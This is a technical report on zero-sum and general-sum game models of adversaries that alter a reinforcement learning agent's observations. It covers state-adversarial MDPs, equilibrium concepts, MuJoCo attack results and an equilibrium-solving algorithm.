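# Zero-sum and general-sum models of adversaries that alter a reinforcement learning agent's observations

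## Reinforcement learning, Markov games and altered observations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize its total numerical reward. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a set of joint angles, and picks an action. A sensor fault or a deliberate attack can make that observation false without changing the world itself. To study the worst outcomes, researchers model the problem as a game in which a second player, the adversary, chooses the false observations.

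*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a car that uses its GPS position to plan a route to a goal. When an error shifts the GPS reading, the car steers in a way that would be correct at the reported position but drives it into a wall from its actual one.

Anyone who trains or tests the car against such errors has to give the adversary an objective. The simplest is the negative of the agent's reward, so that the adversary gains whatever the car loses. Alternatively, the adversary can have its own reward, such as a point for each collision minus a penalty for each reading it alters. This report examines how this choice affects both the theory and the trained agents.

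### One decision-maker

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a transition rule p(s′ | s, a) for the probability of each next state s′, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

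G = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows π, and it satisfies a recursion known as the Bellman equation:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Every MDP has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. This guarantee can fail when there is a second player.

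### Two players, two rewards

In a Markov game, both players act at each step and the next state depends on both actions. Each player has its own reward function, r₁ for the agent and r₂ for the adversary, and tries to maximise its own expected return, V₁(π₁, π₂) or V₂(π₁, π₂). The game is zero-sum if r₁ = −r₂ at every step, while a general-sum game does not require this.

In a one-step game, an agent chooses a fast road or a slow one, and an adversary can block one of the two. The agent receives 3 for the fast road, 1 for the slow road and 0 for a blocked road. The table gives the agent's reward; in the zero-sum version, the adversary receives the negative of that reward.

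| | Adversary blocks fast road | Adversary blocks slow road |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes fast road | 0 | 3 |
| Agent takes slow road | 1 | 0 |

A *best response* is a policy that maximises a player's own return against a fixed policy of the other player. For the agent:

π₁ ∈ argmax over π of V₁(π, π₂)

If the adversary always blocks the fast road, the agent's best response is the slow road, for a reward of 1.

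The *maximin policy* is the agent policy with the highest return against the adversary that hurts it most:

max over π₁ of min over π₂ of V₁(π₁, π₂)

An agent that always takes the same road gets nothing if the adversary blocks that road. If it instead takes the fast road at random with probability 1/4, it averages 3/4 whichever road the adversary blocks, and no other probability guarantees as high an average.

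A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by deviating alone:

V₁(π₁, π₂) ≥ V₁(π₁′, π₂) for every π₁′, and V₂(π₁, π₂) ≥ V₂(π₁, π₂′) for every π₂′

In the zero-sum road game, the agent plays its maximin mixture and the adversary blocks the fast road three quarters of the time, which makes both roads worth 3/4. A zero-sum game may have several equilibria, but they all have the same value, as *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games* (2021) points out.

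A *Stackelberg equilibrium* is the outcome when the agent commits to a policy first and the adversary best-responds:

max over π₁ of V₁(π₁, π₂), where π₂ ∈ argmax over π of V₂(π₁, π)

If the adversary has several equally good replies, it is assumed to choose the one best for the agent in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium and the one worst for the agent in a weak one. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, formulate adversarial training in general as a nested problem of this kind, without fixing the adversary's objective. When the rewards are exactly opposed, the adversary maximises −V₁, which is the same as minimising V₁, so the agent's Stackelberg policy is its maximin policy.

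If the adversary instead earns 1 for stopping the agent on the fast road and 0 otherwise, the game becomes general-sum, even though the agent's rewards are unchanged. In every Nash equilibrium the agent takes the slow road, because if it took the fast road with any positive probability, the adversary would always block that road. Since the agent never takes the fast road, the adversary earns 0 whatever it does. It can therefore block the fast road with any probability from 3/4 to 1, and the agent's expected reward ranges from 3/4 to 1 accordingly, so the game no longer has a single value.

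This example illustrates much of the dispute over formulations. The maximin mixture guarantees the agent 3/4 against any adversary that can block one road, whatever that adversary's reward. This is a strong reason to prefer the zero-sum model when nobody knows who might attack or why. If the adversary earns its reward only on the fast road, always taking the slow road is at least as good, but the agent gets nothing if that assumption is wrong and the adversary blocks the slow road.

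### What an adversary can alter

Changing what an agent observes is different from changing its environment, and a robustness result for one need not hold for the other. The literature distinguishes four channels an adversary can interfere with: observations, states, actions and rewards. On the observation channel, an adversary falsifies a self-driving car's sensor reading before the car decides what to do. On the state channel, it moves the surrounding vehicles or changes how they behave, so that a lane change ends in different traffic. Altering friction or mass also belongs here, because it changes which state comes next. On the action channel, the car chooses one steering angle and the wheels turn by another. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (2020) gives a common form of this, in which the executed action is a weighted mix, (1 − δ)a + δa′,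 of the agent's choice and the adversary's. On the reward channel, an attacker can corrupt the reward while the agent is still learning. Schott and colleagues set this channel aside because a trained agent no longer uses its reward function.

*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) describes one step of the observation game. The adversary sees the true state s and picks a reading s̃ from the perturbation set B(s), which contains the readings it may show in that state. The agent sees only s̃ and draws an action a from π(a | s̃). The next state s′ is then drawn from p(s′ | s, a) and the reward is r(s, a), both of which depend on the true state s.

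A false reading therefore harms the agent only if it changes the action the agent chooses at that step. Schott and colleagues contrast this with altered dynamics, where interference at a single step affects the whole future. An agent that would act the same way on every reading in B(s) loses nothing in state s, whichever reading the adversary picks, but it has no such defence against altered dynamics.

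In an ordinary Markov game, as Zhang and colleagues note, both players see the true state, but in the observation game only the adversary does. The observation game also differs from a partially observable MDP, the usual model of noisy sensors. A partially observable MDP fixes in advance the probability of each observation in each state, whereas in the observation game those probabilities depend on the adversary's policy, which the adversary can adapt to the agent.

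In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 robust learning methods under 273 disturbance configurations and found that the channel a method was built for did not reliably predict where it helped. This is a reason to test an agent on the channel that matters rather than infer its robustness from the channel its training method was designed for.

### Learning algorithms and test tasks

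Nobody can solve a walking robot's Bellman equation by hand, so both players' policies are usually neural networks that learn from sampled runs. A policy-gradient method lets the policy act for a while and estimates how much better each action turned out than the average from that state, a quantity known as the advantage. It then adjusts the network so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely. Too large an adjustment can wreck a policy that was working. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, limits the step. If ρ is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and A is its advantage, PPO maximises the average of

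min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) A )

where "clip" holds ρ between 1 − c and 1 + c, and c is often 0.2. Once a good action has become 20 per cent more likely, raising its probability further in that round earns nothing. The adversary can learn in the same way. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its agents against three learned attacks, two of them PPO-trained policies, and trains a fresh attacker for every agent.

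Most experiments use a handful of simple robots simulated in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) describes the first three robots in the table. Ant has 111 readings in the version of the task used by Zhang and colleagues and 105 in the version used in *Admissable* (2026).

| Task | Body | Powered joints | Readings | Perturbation radius ε in Zhang and colleagues |
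|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | one leg, moves in a plane | 3 | 11 | 0.075 |
| Walker2d | two legs, moves in a plane | 6 | 17 | 0.05 |
| HalfCheetah | torso and two legs, moves in a plane | 6 | 17 | not tested |
| Ant | four legs | 8 | 105 or 111 | 0.2 |

The agent is rewarded mainly for forward speed, with a small penalty for effort. Hopper, Walker2d and Ant add a bonus for every step the robot stays up, and a run ends when the robot falls, so the agent loses all the reward it would have received afterwards. On these three tasks, an adversary rewarded for falls and one rewarded for low return therefore have heavily overlapping aims. In HalfCheetah, a fall doesn't end the run, so the two aims can diverge.

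The radius ε sets the adversary's power. Zhang and colleagues let it show any reading in

B(s) = { ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every component i }

after rescaling the components to a comparable spread. The adversary may thus move all the sensors at once, each by at most ε. The radii look harmless, and against random errors they nearly are. A PPO agent on Hopper averaged 3,168 with clean readings and 2,915 with random errors of the permitted size, a gap well inside the spread between runs. The most damaging of four deliberate attacks, at the same radius, brought it down to 734. On Walker2d the three figures were 4,620, 4,480 and 914. Noise tests, then, reveal very little about the worst case. Even the lowest figures are only upper limits on it, since a better adversary might do more harm.

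### From opponents to false readings

*Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) brought Markov games from game theory into machine learning. Littman treated only the zero-sum case, which needs a single reward function, and acknowledged that this leaves out cooperation. The paper's algorithm, minimax-Q, solves a small payoff table like the one above in each state. Littman tested it on a grid version of soccer, then froze each trained policy and trained a challenger to beat it. Policies from ordinary Q-learning, which looks for deterministic play, could not score against their challengers. The minimax-Q policies won 35 and 37.5 per cent of their games, below the 50 per cent that a perfect policy would secure.

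Pinto and colleagues applied the idea to simulated robots in 2017 and called it robust adversarial reinforcement learning. They wanted agents to cope with possible differences between simulator and reality, such as in friction or mass. Following H-infinity control, an engineering approach that designs for the worst disturbance, they modelled all such differences as extra forces. The adversary pushed on Hopper's foot, on both of Walker2d's feet, or on HalfCheetah's torso and feet, and its reward was the exact negative of the agent's. The agent learned while the adversary's policy was held fixed, then the adversary learned while the agent's was fixed, and so on in alternation. Over 50 training runs per task, these agents reached a higher average return than agents from standard training on HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Hopper and Walker2d, even with no adversary present. Pinto and colleagues also warned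 that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the agent from doing the task. Both players saw the true state, so these results concern changes in the dynamics and give no direct evidence about altered observations.

Work on altered observations grew out of image classification, where tiny changes to a picture can change a network's answer. *RoAd-RL* (2026) credits Huang and colleagues, who attacked Atari-playing agents in 2017, with the first systematic demonstration that reinforcement learning policies have the same weakness. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues formalised the problem as the state-adversarial MDP, in which the adversary minimises the agent's return. A zero-sum adversary has remained the default since. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty tasks, describes adversarial disturbance on any channel as a two-player zero-sum game.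 Schott and colleagues also describe a second objective, in which the adversary maximises a specially designed reward, such as one for making the vehicle crash.

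## How an observation adversary becomes a player in a game

Zhang and colleagues built the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP) by adding only a perturbation set B(s) to an ordinary MDP, leaving the dynamics and the agent's reward unchanged. When the agent's policy is fixed, only the adversary makes decisions, and its problem is an ordinary MDP. The SA-MDP becomes a game in the full sense when the agent can also choose its policy.

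### The worst case for a fixed agent

In each step of an SA-MDP, the adversary uses its policy ν to choose a reading s̃ = ν(s) from the set B(s). The agent acts on s̃, while the reward and the next state depend on the true state s. Zhang and colleagues assume that ν depends only on the current state and does not change over time. This suits attacks on a trained network because its weights no longer change, so the same state always leads to the same false reading.

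With both policies fixed, the pair behaves like a single policy that takes action a in state s with probability π(a | ν(s)), and the usual Bellman equation gives its value. For the worst case, the adversary picks the most damaging reading in every state:

V(s) = min over s̃ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | s̃) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The minimum accounts for future losses as well as the immediate one, so the adversary may accept a step that looks harmless now if it leads the agent to a worse state.

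Since V appears on both sides, the equation can be solved by repetition. The procedure starts with V = 0 in every state, puts that guess into the right-hand side, and uses the result as the next guess. Zhang and colleagues prove that this converges to a unique answer. If two guesses differ by at most d in any state, then for a given reading their reward terms are identical and their future terms differ by at most γd. Minimising over readings cannot widen the gap, because the worst reading under one guess is also available under the other. Each round therefore multiplies the largest difference by γ or less, which makes the procedure a contraction. With γ = 0.99, the error falls below 1 per cent of its starting size after 459 rounds.

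A small example from the same paper has three states in a ring. In each state the agent can stay or move on to the next. It earns 1 for moving out of the first state and 1 for every step it stays in either of the other two. With γ = 0.99, the best policy has a return of 100 from every state. If the adversary may show any state in place of any other, it can make an agent following that policy stay where it should move and move where it should stay, and the return drops to 0. An agent that stays or moves with equal probability in every state earns 50 with or without the adversary.

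The coin-flipping agent is immune because its behaviour doesn't depend on the reading. Zhang and colleagues generalise this into a bound on the lost return. If V₀ is the value of a policy without an adversary and V its value under the worst one, then in every state

V₀(s) − V(s) ≤ α × max over all states s and all s̃ in B(s) of D( π(· | s), π(· | s̃) )

α = 2 [ 1 + γ / (1 − γ)² ] × max |r|

D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum, over all actions, of the absolute difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give each action. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no action in common.

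The bound is numerically very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, α is 19,802, but no policy on the ring can lose more than 100, so the bound is informative there only if the distance stays below about 0.005. It is mainly useful as a reason to penalise an agent during training for acting differently on different readings in B(s). The bound also compares a policy only with its own clean return. The coin-flipping agent loses nothing under attack, but its clean return is half the best possible.

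Like the maximin guarantee in the road game, the bound holds whatever the adversary's reward is, as long as the adversary is limited to the same B(s).

### The adversary's own MDP

To the adversary, a fixed agent is part of the environment. The adversary picks an observation, the agent chooses an action according to fixed probabilities, and the environment moves to a new state. Zhang and colleagues prove that the worst-case adversary is the optimal policy of the following MDP.

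| Element | In the adversary's MDP |
|---|---|
| States | the true states s |
| Actions | the readings s̃ in B(s) |
| Transition rule | p̂(s′ ∣ s, s̃) = Σₐ π(a ∣ s̃) p(s′ ∣ s, a) |
| Reward, zero-sum | −Σₐ π(a ∣ s̃) r(s, a) |
| Reward, decoupled | Σₐ π(a ∣ s̃) g(s, a), for any function g |
| Discount factor | γ |

The proof covers the zero-sum reward. In it, the adversary can show the agent any state, but it receives a penalty for showing one outside B(s) that is too large for any later gain to offset. An optimal adversary therefore always shows a state in B(s).

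Every MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, so the adversary gains nothing by randomising against a fixed agent. It can learn its policy with any reinforcement learning algorithm, and it only needs to run the agent, not see inside the agent's network. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) relies on the same fact when it trains a deep Q-network, a standard value-learning method, to attack a trained agent that has been frozen.

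Adversaries trained in this way do much more harm than earlier attacks. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained such an adversary with PPO. On HalfCheetah, with ε = 0.15, an ordinary PPO agent had an average return of 7,117 with clean observations. The strongest earlier attack made the robot stop, reducing the return to 489, while the learned adversary made it run backwards, for a return of −660. On Ant, the three returns were 5,687, 268 and −872. The difference was smaller on Hopper, where the return was 794 under the earlier attack and 636 under the learned one, probably because a fall ends the run before the agent can lose more.

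The advantage comes from planning ahead. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (2021) points out that an optimal attack has to minimise the rewards over the whole trajectory, not just the next one.

The idea is older than the SA-MDP. Gupta and Yang's *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Observer Design in Autonomous Systems under Cyber Attacks* (2018) trained an adversary against a fixed controller that balanced a pendulum on a cart. The adversary could alter only one reading, the sine of the pendulum's angle θ from the vertical, by at most about 0.016. The controller received a reward of 0.08 − |sin θ| per step, and the adversary received the negative of that reward. The adversary had little effect for about the first 1,900 training episodes, then improved sharply.

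When the agent sees images, the adversary's MDP becomes very large, because both its states and its actions are images. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) replaces it with a smaller equivalent. A false observation affects the agent's behavior only through the action probabilities it produces, and an Atari game has at most 18 actions. The adversary therefore learns in which direction to push those probabilities, and a separate calculation finds a permitted image that pushes them as far that way as possible. The paper proves that an optimal policy for the smaller problem yields an optimal observation adversary. This method requires the attacker to know the agent's policy, whereas solving the original MDP can treat the agent as a black box.

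### Where the modeller chooses the adversary's aim

In the table above, the adversary's aim appears only in the reward. The states, the permitted readings and the transition rule are the same whether the adversary wants to minimise the agent's return, cause a crash or save effort. For a general reward g, the adversary's value U satisfies

U(s) = max over s̃ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | s̃) [ g(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) U(s′) ]

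The contraction argument still works, because the reward terms cancel as before. If g = −r, then U = −V, and one equation gives both players' values. With any other g, the modeller must first solve for the adversary's policy and then compute the agent's return under it. That return may not be unique, because it can depend on how the adversary breaks ties.

An adversary's decoupled reward doesn't have to conflict with the agent's. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) considers agents that maximise reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. One of its adversaries picks readings that maximise the cost, and another picks readings that maximise the agent's own reward. The second attack also makes the agent unsafe. The agent already earns the highest reward that any safe policy can, so readings that raise the reward further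 must push the cost over the limit. Anyone who monitored only the reward would see an improvement. A zero-sum adversary defined on the reward alone would never choose this attack.

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the construction in its most general form. It splits each step into four moments, one for each channel, in the order state, observation, action, reward. The adversary's problem is again an MDP, called the meta-MDP because it is built on the real environment. Its states record what has happened so far within the step, so they take the forms s, (s, o), (s, o, a) and (s, o, a, r). At (s, o), for example, the adversary replaces the observation o with a permitted o†. The agent then takes action a with probability π(a | o†), and the next meta-state is (s, o†, a).

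The modeller can switch off a channel by permitting only the unaltered value at that channel's moment. The observation-only adversary is the special case in which every channel except observations is switched off. The adversary receives its reward once per step, at the fourth moment. The meta-MDP uses the discount factor γ^(1/4) so that the four moments of a step together discount by γ.

The adversary's reward is a function g(s, a, r) of the state, the agent's action and the reward the agent receives. McMahan and colleagues single out two cases:

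- g = −r, for an adversary that wants to do as much damage as possible. This is the zero-sum game.
- g = 1 if a = π†(s) and 0 otherwise, for an adversary that wants the agent to follow a target policy π† as often as possible.

If the rewards take finitely many values or the adversary leaves them unchanged, it can compute an optimal attack for any g of this form in time polynomial in the size of the environment and of the agent's policy, or learn one from a polynomial number of samples. A decoupled adversary is therefore computationally no harder to build than a zero-sum one, as long as the agent stays fixed. However, these bounds grow with the number of states and observations, which is very large in image-based tasks. The result is of little practical help there, and methods like that of Sun and colleagues remain necessary.

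The construction also covers agents with a finite memory. The meta-state must then include the contents of that memory, which makes the problem larger.

### An attack on a ten-by-ten grid

McMahan and colleagues demonstrate the attacks on a 10-by-10 grid in which some cells contain lava. The agent starts in the top-left corner and its goal is the bottom-right corner. At each of 20 steps, it can move one cell in any of four directions or stay still. It earns 1 for entering the goal and another 1 for each step it remains there, and it loses 20 whenever it enters lava. The shortest route takes 18 moves, so an optimal agent earns 1 on each of steps 18, 19 and 20, for a value of 3.

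The adversary can use its channel without restriction while the agent is in the top-right or bottom-left region, but it cannot interfere elsewhere. The adversary's reward is g = −r. The agent keeps following the policy that was optimal without an adversary, and that policy leads through the top-right region.

| Situation | Agent's value |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3 |
| Optimal attack on the perceived state | −100 |
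| Optimal attack on the true state | 0 |
| Optimal attack on the action | −160 |
| Defence policy, strongest attack | 3 |

The agent fails to reach the goal in all three attacks on the original policy. Each entry into lava subtracts 20 points, so −100 corresponds to five entries and −160 to eight.

Moving the agent to another cell does the least damage, though it might seem the most powerful attack. McMahan and colleagues explain that the adversary can put the agent into lava, but the agent then leaves at once. It still observes its true position, so its policy makes sensible moves from there. Under a perceived-state attack, the agent observes a false position and makes moves that would be right there but take it into the lava from its real cell. The action attack is stronger still because the adversary can impose any of the five actions, whereas a false observation can only produce actions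 that the agent's policy takes somewhere on the grid.

The same grid shows how much the choice of g matters. Suppose the agent, the grid and the permitted readings stay the same, but the adversary now earns 1 each time the agent stays put. This is the target-policy reward with "stay" as the target everywhere. As soon as the agent enters the top-right region, the adversary can show it the goal cell. The agent's policy at the goal is to stay, so it stands still for the rest of the run. The adversary gets the highest reward available to it, and the agent's value is 0 instead of −100.

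### When the agent can choose too

In the last row of the table, the agent can change its policy. It knows which regions are exposed and takes a path between them that still reaches the goal in time, so its value is 3 even under the strongest attack. The agent loses no value by being robust here because a safe route exists that is equally short. It has no such route in the MuJoCo experiments, where the adversary can perturb the readings in every state.

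To model this choice, McMahan and colleagues add a fifth moment to the step, between the observation attack and the action attack. At this moment the agent sees only the altered observation o† and may pick any action. The adversary moves at the other four. The players never move at the same time and the agent sees only part of the state, so the model is a partially observable turn-based stochastic game. The agent's reward is the one it receives, the adversary's reward is still g, and the discount factor becomes γ^(1/5).

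In each step, the adversary chooses what the agent observes before the agent acts. But the agent commits to its policy before the adversary chooses one, so finding a good defence is a Stackelberg problem. This is much harder than finding a good attack, and even approximating the best defence is NP-hard in general.

Researchers seem to disagree about whether the SA-MDP is a game. Zhang and colleagues distinguish it from the two-player Markov game, while Kaplowitz and colleagues treat it as a two-player zero-sum game and Venkatesh and colleagues treat it as a Stackelberg game. Two years before the SA-MDP, Gupta and Yang formulated a zero-sum game between the adversary and a filter designed to recover the true state and pass it to the fixed controller.

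These positions are compatible. The SA-MDP is a game, but unlike a standard Markov game, it has one-sided information because only the adversary sees the true state.

When the modeller fixes the adversary's policy instead of the agent's, the agent's problem depends on what the adversary alters. In the robust adversarial reinforcement learning of Pinto and colleagues, the adversary applies forces to the robot, so a fixed adversary is part of the physics and the agent faces an ordinary MDP. In an SA-MDP, a fixed adversary acts as a faulty sensor that shows reading s̃ in state s with probability ν(s̃ | s), and Zhang and colleagues proved in 2021 that the agent then faces a partially observable MDP. In an SA-MDP, the agent therefore has a harder kind of problem against a fixed adversary than the adversary has against a fixed agent.

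In one example, an agent moves through a small grid with traps, and the adversary can show it any cell next to its real one. An agent that was optimal without an adversary repeatedly ran into a trap. When the same adversary was held fixed, a solver for partially observable MDPs found a controller with eight internal memory states that earned close to the perfect reward. This shows that memory can make up for false observations, but only against an adversary that doesn't adapt to the new controller.

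Game theorists call a game with this information structure a one-sided partially observable stochastic game. In the definition used by *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025), one player observes everything and the other only part, both act at the same time, and there is a single reward function. An SA-MDP doesn't quite fit, because its players take turns. Kaplowitz and colleagues close the gap by splitting each step in two:

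- In the first half, the adversary chooses a reading from B(s), while the agent has only a dummy action available. The environment moves to a placeholder state that remembers s, and the agent receives the reading.
- In the second half, the agent chooses a real action and the adversary has only a dummy one. The agent earns its reward, and the environment moves from s to s′ with the original probabilities.

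Each half-step has discount factor √γ. The reward at step t arrives after 2t + 1 half-steps, so multiplying it by 1/√γ restores its original weight of γᵗ. Every policy in the SA-MDP corresponds to exactly one permitted policy in the new game, and every pair of policies has the same value in both. The two games therefore have the same equilibria.

Kaplowitz and colleagues set the adversary's payoff to the negative of the agent's reward, but the two half-steps would also work if the adversary had a decoupled reward g. The agent would be just as uncertain about the true state. Their solver, however, requires a game with a single value, because it converges on that value from above and below.

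## Equilibria when the two rewards are exactly opposed

Let V(π₁, π₂) be the agent's return, so that the adversary receives −V. If the agent commits to a policy first, the most it can guarantee is the maximin on the left below. If the adversary commits first, the agent's best reply earns the minimax on the right. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so

max over π₁ of min over π₂ of V ≤ min over π₂ of max over π₁ of V

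By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the two sides are equal when each player has finitely many plans and can choose among them at random. The number they both equal is called the value of the game, which is 3/4 in the road game.

Equilibria are also interchangeable. Suppose (π₁, π₂) and (π₁′, π₂′) are both Nash equilibria. The adversary cannot gain by leaving the first pair and the agent cannot gain by leaving the second, so

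V(π₁, π₂) ≤ V(π₁, π₂′) ≤ V(π₁′, π₂′)

Swapping the roles of the two pairs gives the reverse inequalities, so all these returns are equal and (π₁, π₂′) is also an equilibrium. The agent can therefore compute its policy from any equilibrium without knowing which equilibrium the adversary is playing.

The order of commitment does not change the agent's policy or its return either. McMahan and colleagues use the fact that weak Stackelberg, strong Stackelberg and Nash solutions coincide when the rewards are opposed. The adversary's reply can still differ. Once the agent has committed to taking the fast road with probability 1/4, always blocking that road is a best response for the adversary. It is not part of a Nash equilibrium, because the agent would then switch to the slow road.

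These guarantees also hold in Markov games with finitely many states and actions where both players see the state, which is the setting of *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026). In such games, each player also has a single policy that is optimal from every starting state. Such a policy may not exist when the adversary controls what the agent sees.

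### Three states and no best policy

Zhang and colleagues proved this with the ring of three states described earlier, where the agent earns a reward for moving in state 1 and for staying in states 2 and 3, and the adversary may show it any state. The table gives returns under the worst adversary for γ = 0.99. The first four rows are their results, and the last two are returns for two more policies, calculated by the same rules.

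| Policy | Start in state 1 | Start in state 2 | Start in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Stay or move with equal probability | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Move once, then always stay | 100 | 99 | 0 |

A deterministic policy without memory assigns "stay" or "move" to each of the three readings, so there are eight such policies. Six stay on some readings and move on others, so the adversary can always show a reading that triggers the wrong action, and the return is 0. Of the other two, always staying earns nothing from state 1, and always moving earns less than 50 from every state. Unlike in an ordinary MDP, no deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin-flipping agent from every starting state.

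Randomising doesn't produce a policy that is best from every starting state either. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, since always staying does. It must therefore stay with certainty on every reading the adversary might show in those states, which means on all three readings. But then it also stays in state 1 and earns 0 there, while the coin-flipping agent earns 50.

An agent that stays with probability 0.9 does better than the coin-flipping agent from every starting state. It achieves 60.7 from state 1, which is about the most that any memoryless policy can guarantee there, because the adversary can show the same reading at every step and so reduce any memoryless policy to a single fixed probability of staying.

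*What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) proves the same non-existence result for teams of agents when an adversary alters their observations. The cause is the hidden state, not the adversary's presence alone. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers adversaries that change the transition probabilities while the agent still sees the true state. In one such model, the best policy depends on how many times the adversary has departed from the normal probabilities. An agent that tracks both this count and the current state has a policy that is optimal from every starting state.

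### What memory adds

Zhang and colleagues suggested history-dependent policies as a possible solution, and the last row of the table shows their advantage. An agent that knows it starts in state 1 can get the maximum return of 100 by moving once and then staying forever. It only needs to remember that it has already moved, so it can ignore its sensor.

However, the same policy earns nothing from state 3, and Kaplowitz and colleagues proved that no amount of memory solves this. Suppose a history-dependent policy were best from every start. It would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3 and at least 50 from state 1. The proof then has three steps:

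1. Start in state 1 with an adversary that always shows the truth. To earn anything, the agent must at some point move with positive probability. Until then, its history consists only of the reading "state 1" and its own decisions to stay.
2. Start in state 3 instead, with an adversary that shows "state 1" at every step. The agent sees exactly the same history, so it stays up to the same point and then moves with the same positive probability.
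3. In state 3 that move earns 0 instead of 1 and takes the agent to state 1. Its return from state 3 is therefore below 100, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof assumes that the agent does not see its rewards while it acts. If it did, it could stay for one step, and a reward of 0 would reveal that it was in state 1. It could then move and stay, earning 99 from state 1 and 100 from the other two. No policy would be best from every start even then, but the sacrifice would be only 1 point of reward. Many deployed agents receive no reward signal, so the assumption is often realistic.

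Kaplowitz and colleagues also proved that a Nash equilibrium exists if the probability of starting in each state is fixed, there are finitely many states and actions, and both players can base their choices on everything they have observed and done. Under these conditions, the agent's maximin policies are exactly the policies it plays in Nash equilibria.

If the game ends after N steps, there are finitely many possible histories and finitely many complete plans for responding to them, so the minimax theorem applies to random choices among plans. A theorem by Harold Kuhn (1953) then allows each player to randomise step by step instead of drawing a whole plan in advance, provided that it forgets nothing. For an endless game with rewards of at most R in size, ignoring everything after step N changes the return by at most

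R γᴺ / (1 − γ)

If each reward has magnitude at most R = 1 and the discount factor is γ = 0.99, ignoring all rewards after the first 1,000 steps changes the discounted return by at most 0.0043. As the cutoff N grows, some sequence of equilibria of the games truncated at N steps converges to an equilibrium of the infinite-horizon game.

Suppose the agent on the ring is equally likely to start in any of the three states. In one equilibrium, the agent always stays and the adversary always shows state 1, which gives an average return of 66.7. The adversary cannot lower this return because the agent ignores the readings. Since the reading is always the same, the three states remain equally likely whatever the agent does, so it cannot improve on staying, which earns an average of 2/3 per step, compared with 1/3 for moving.

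This equilibrium policy is optimal on average over the starting states but earns nothing from state 1. An agent that needs a guarantee from every starting state can do better by drawing 0, 1 or 2 at random, moving that many times and then staying. It earns about 66.3 from each state, above the 60.7 that a memoryless policy can guarantee from state 1. A policy that is robustly optimal for one distribution of starting states may therefore be poor for another.

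### Computing an equilibrium

Zhang and colleagues noted in their 2021 paper that their original work had given no explicit algorithm for solving an SA-MDP. Kaplowitz and colleagues supply one for a fixed starting distribution, which relies on converting the SA-MDP into a one-sided game. The conversion also preserves approximate equilibria. A pair of strategies is an ε-Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain more than ε by deviating, and every ε-Nash equilibrium in one game corresponds to an ε-Nash equilibrium in the other.

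The solver adapts heuristic search value iteration, which Horák and colleagues had extended to one-sided games in 2023. It works with beliefs, which are probability distributions over the true state given what the agent has observed and done. For every belief it keeps a lower and an upper bound on the game's value. These start as the returns from earning the smallest or the largest possible reward forever. From the starting belief, the solver repeats three operations:

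1. It solves the one-step game at the current belief by linear programming, once with the lower bounds standing in for the future and once with the upper bounds. In each state, the adversary may only choose readings from B(s).
2. It uses the two solutions to tighten the bounds at that belief.
3. It moves on to the action and reading that contribute most to the remaining uncertainty, weighted by their probability.

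The algorithm stops when the bounds at the starting belief are within ε of each other. The lower bound then gives the agent's policy and the upper bound gives the adversary's, and these policies form an ε-Nash equilibrium. While acting, the agent follows the stored plan that matches its own actions and readings, so it doesn't need to track its belief, which would require knowing the adversary's policy.

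Kaplowitz and colleagues measured the cost on randomly generated games with four actions, in which the adversary could make any state look like one of its neighbours. The figures for depths 2 to 8 are averages over five random seeds.

| Steps in the game | States | Solving time (seconds) | Explorations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | under 0.01 | 6 |
| 4 | 743 | 0.08 | 28 |
| 6 | 12,263 | 1.48 | 257 |
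| 8 | 196,583 | 52.49 | 2,564 |
| 10 | 3.1 million | 2,200 | 18,000 |

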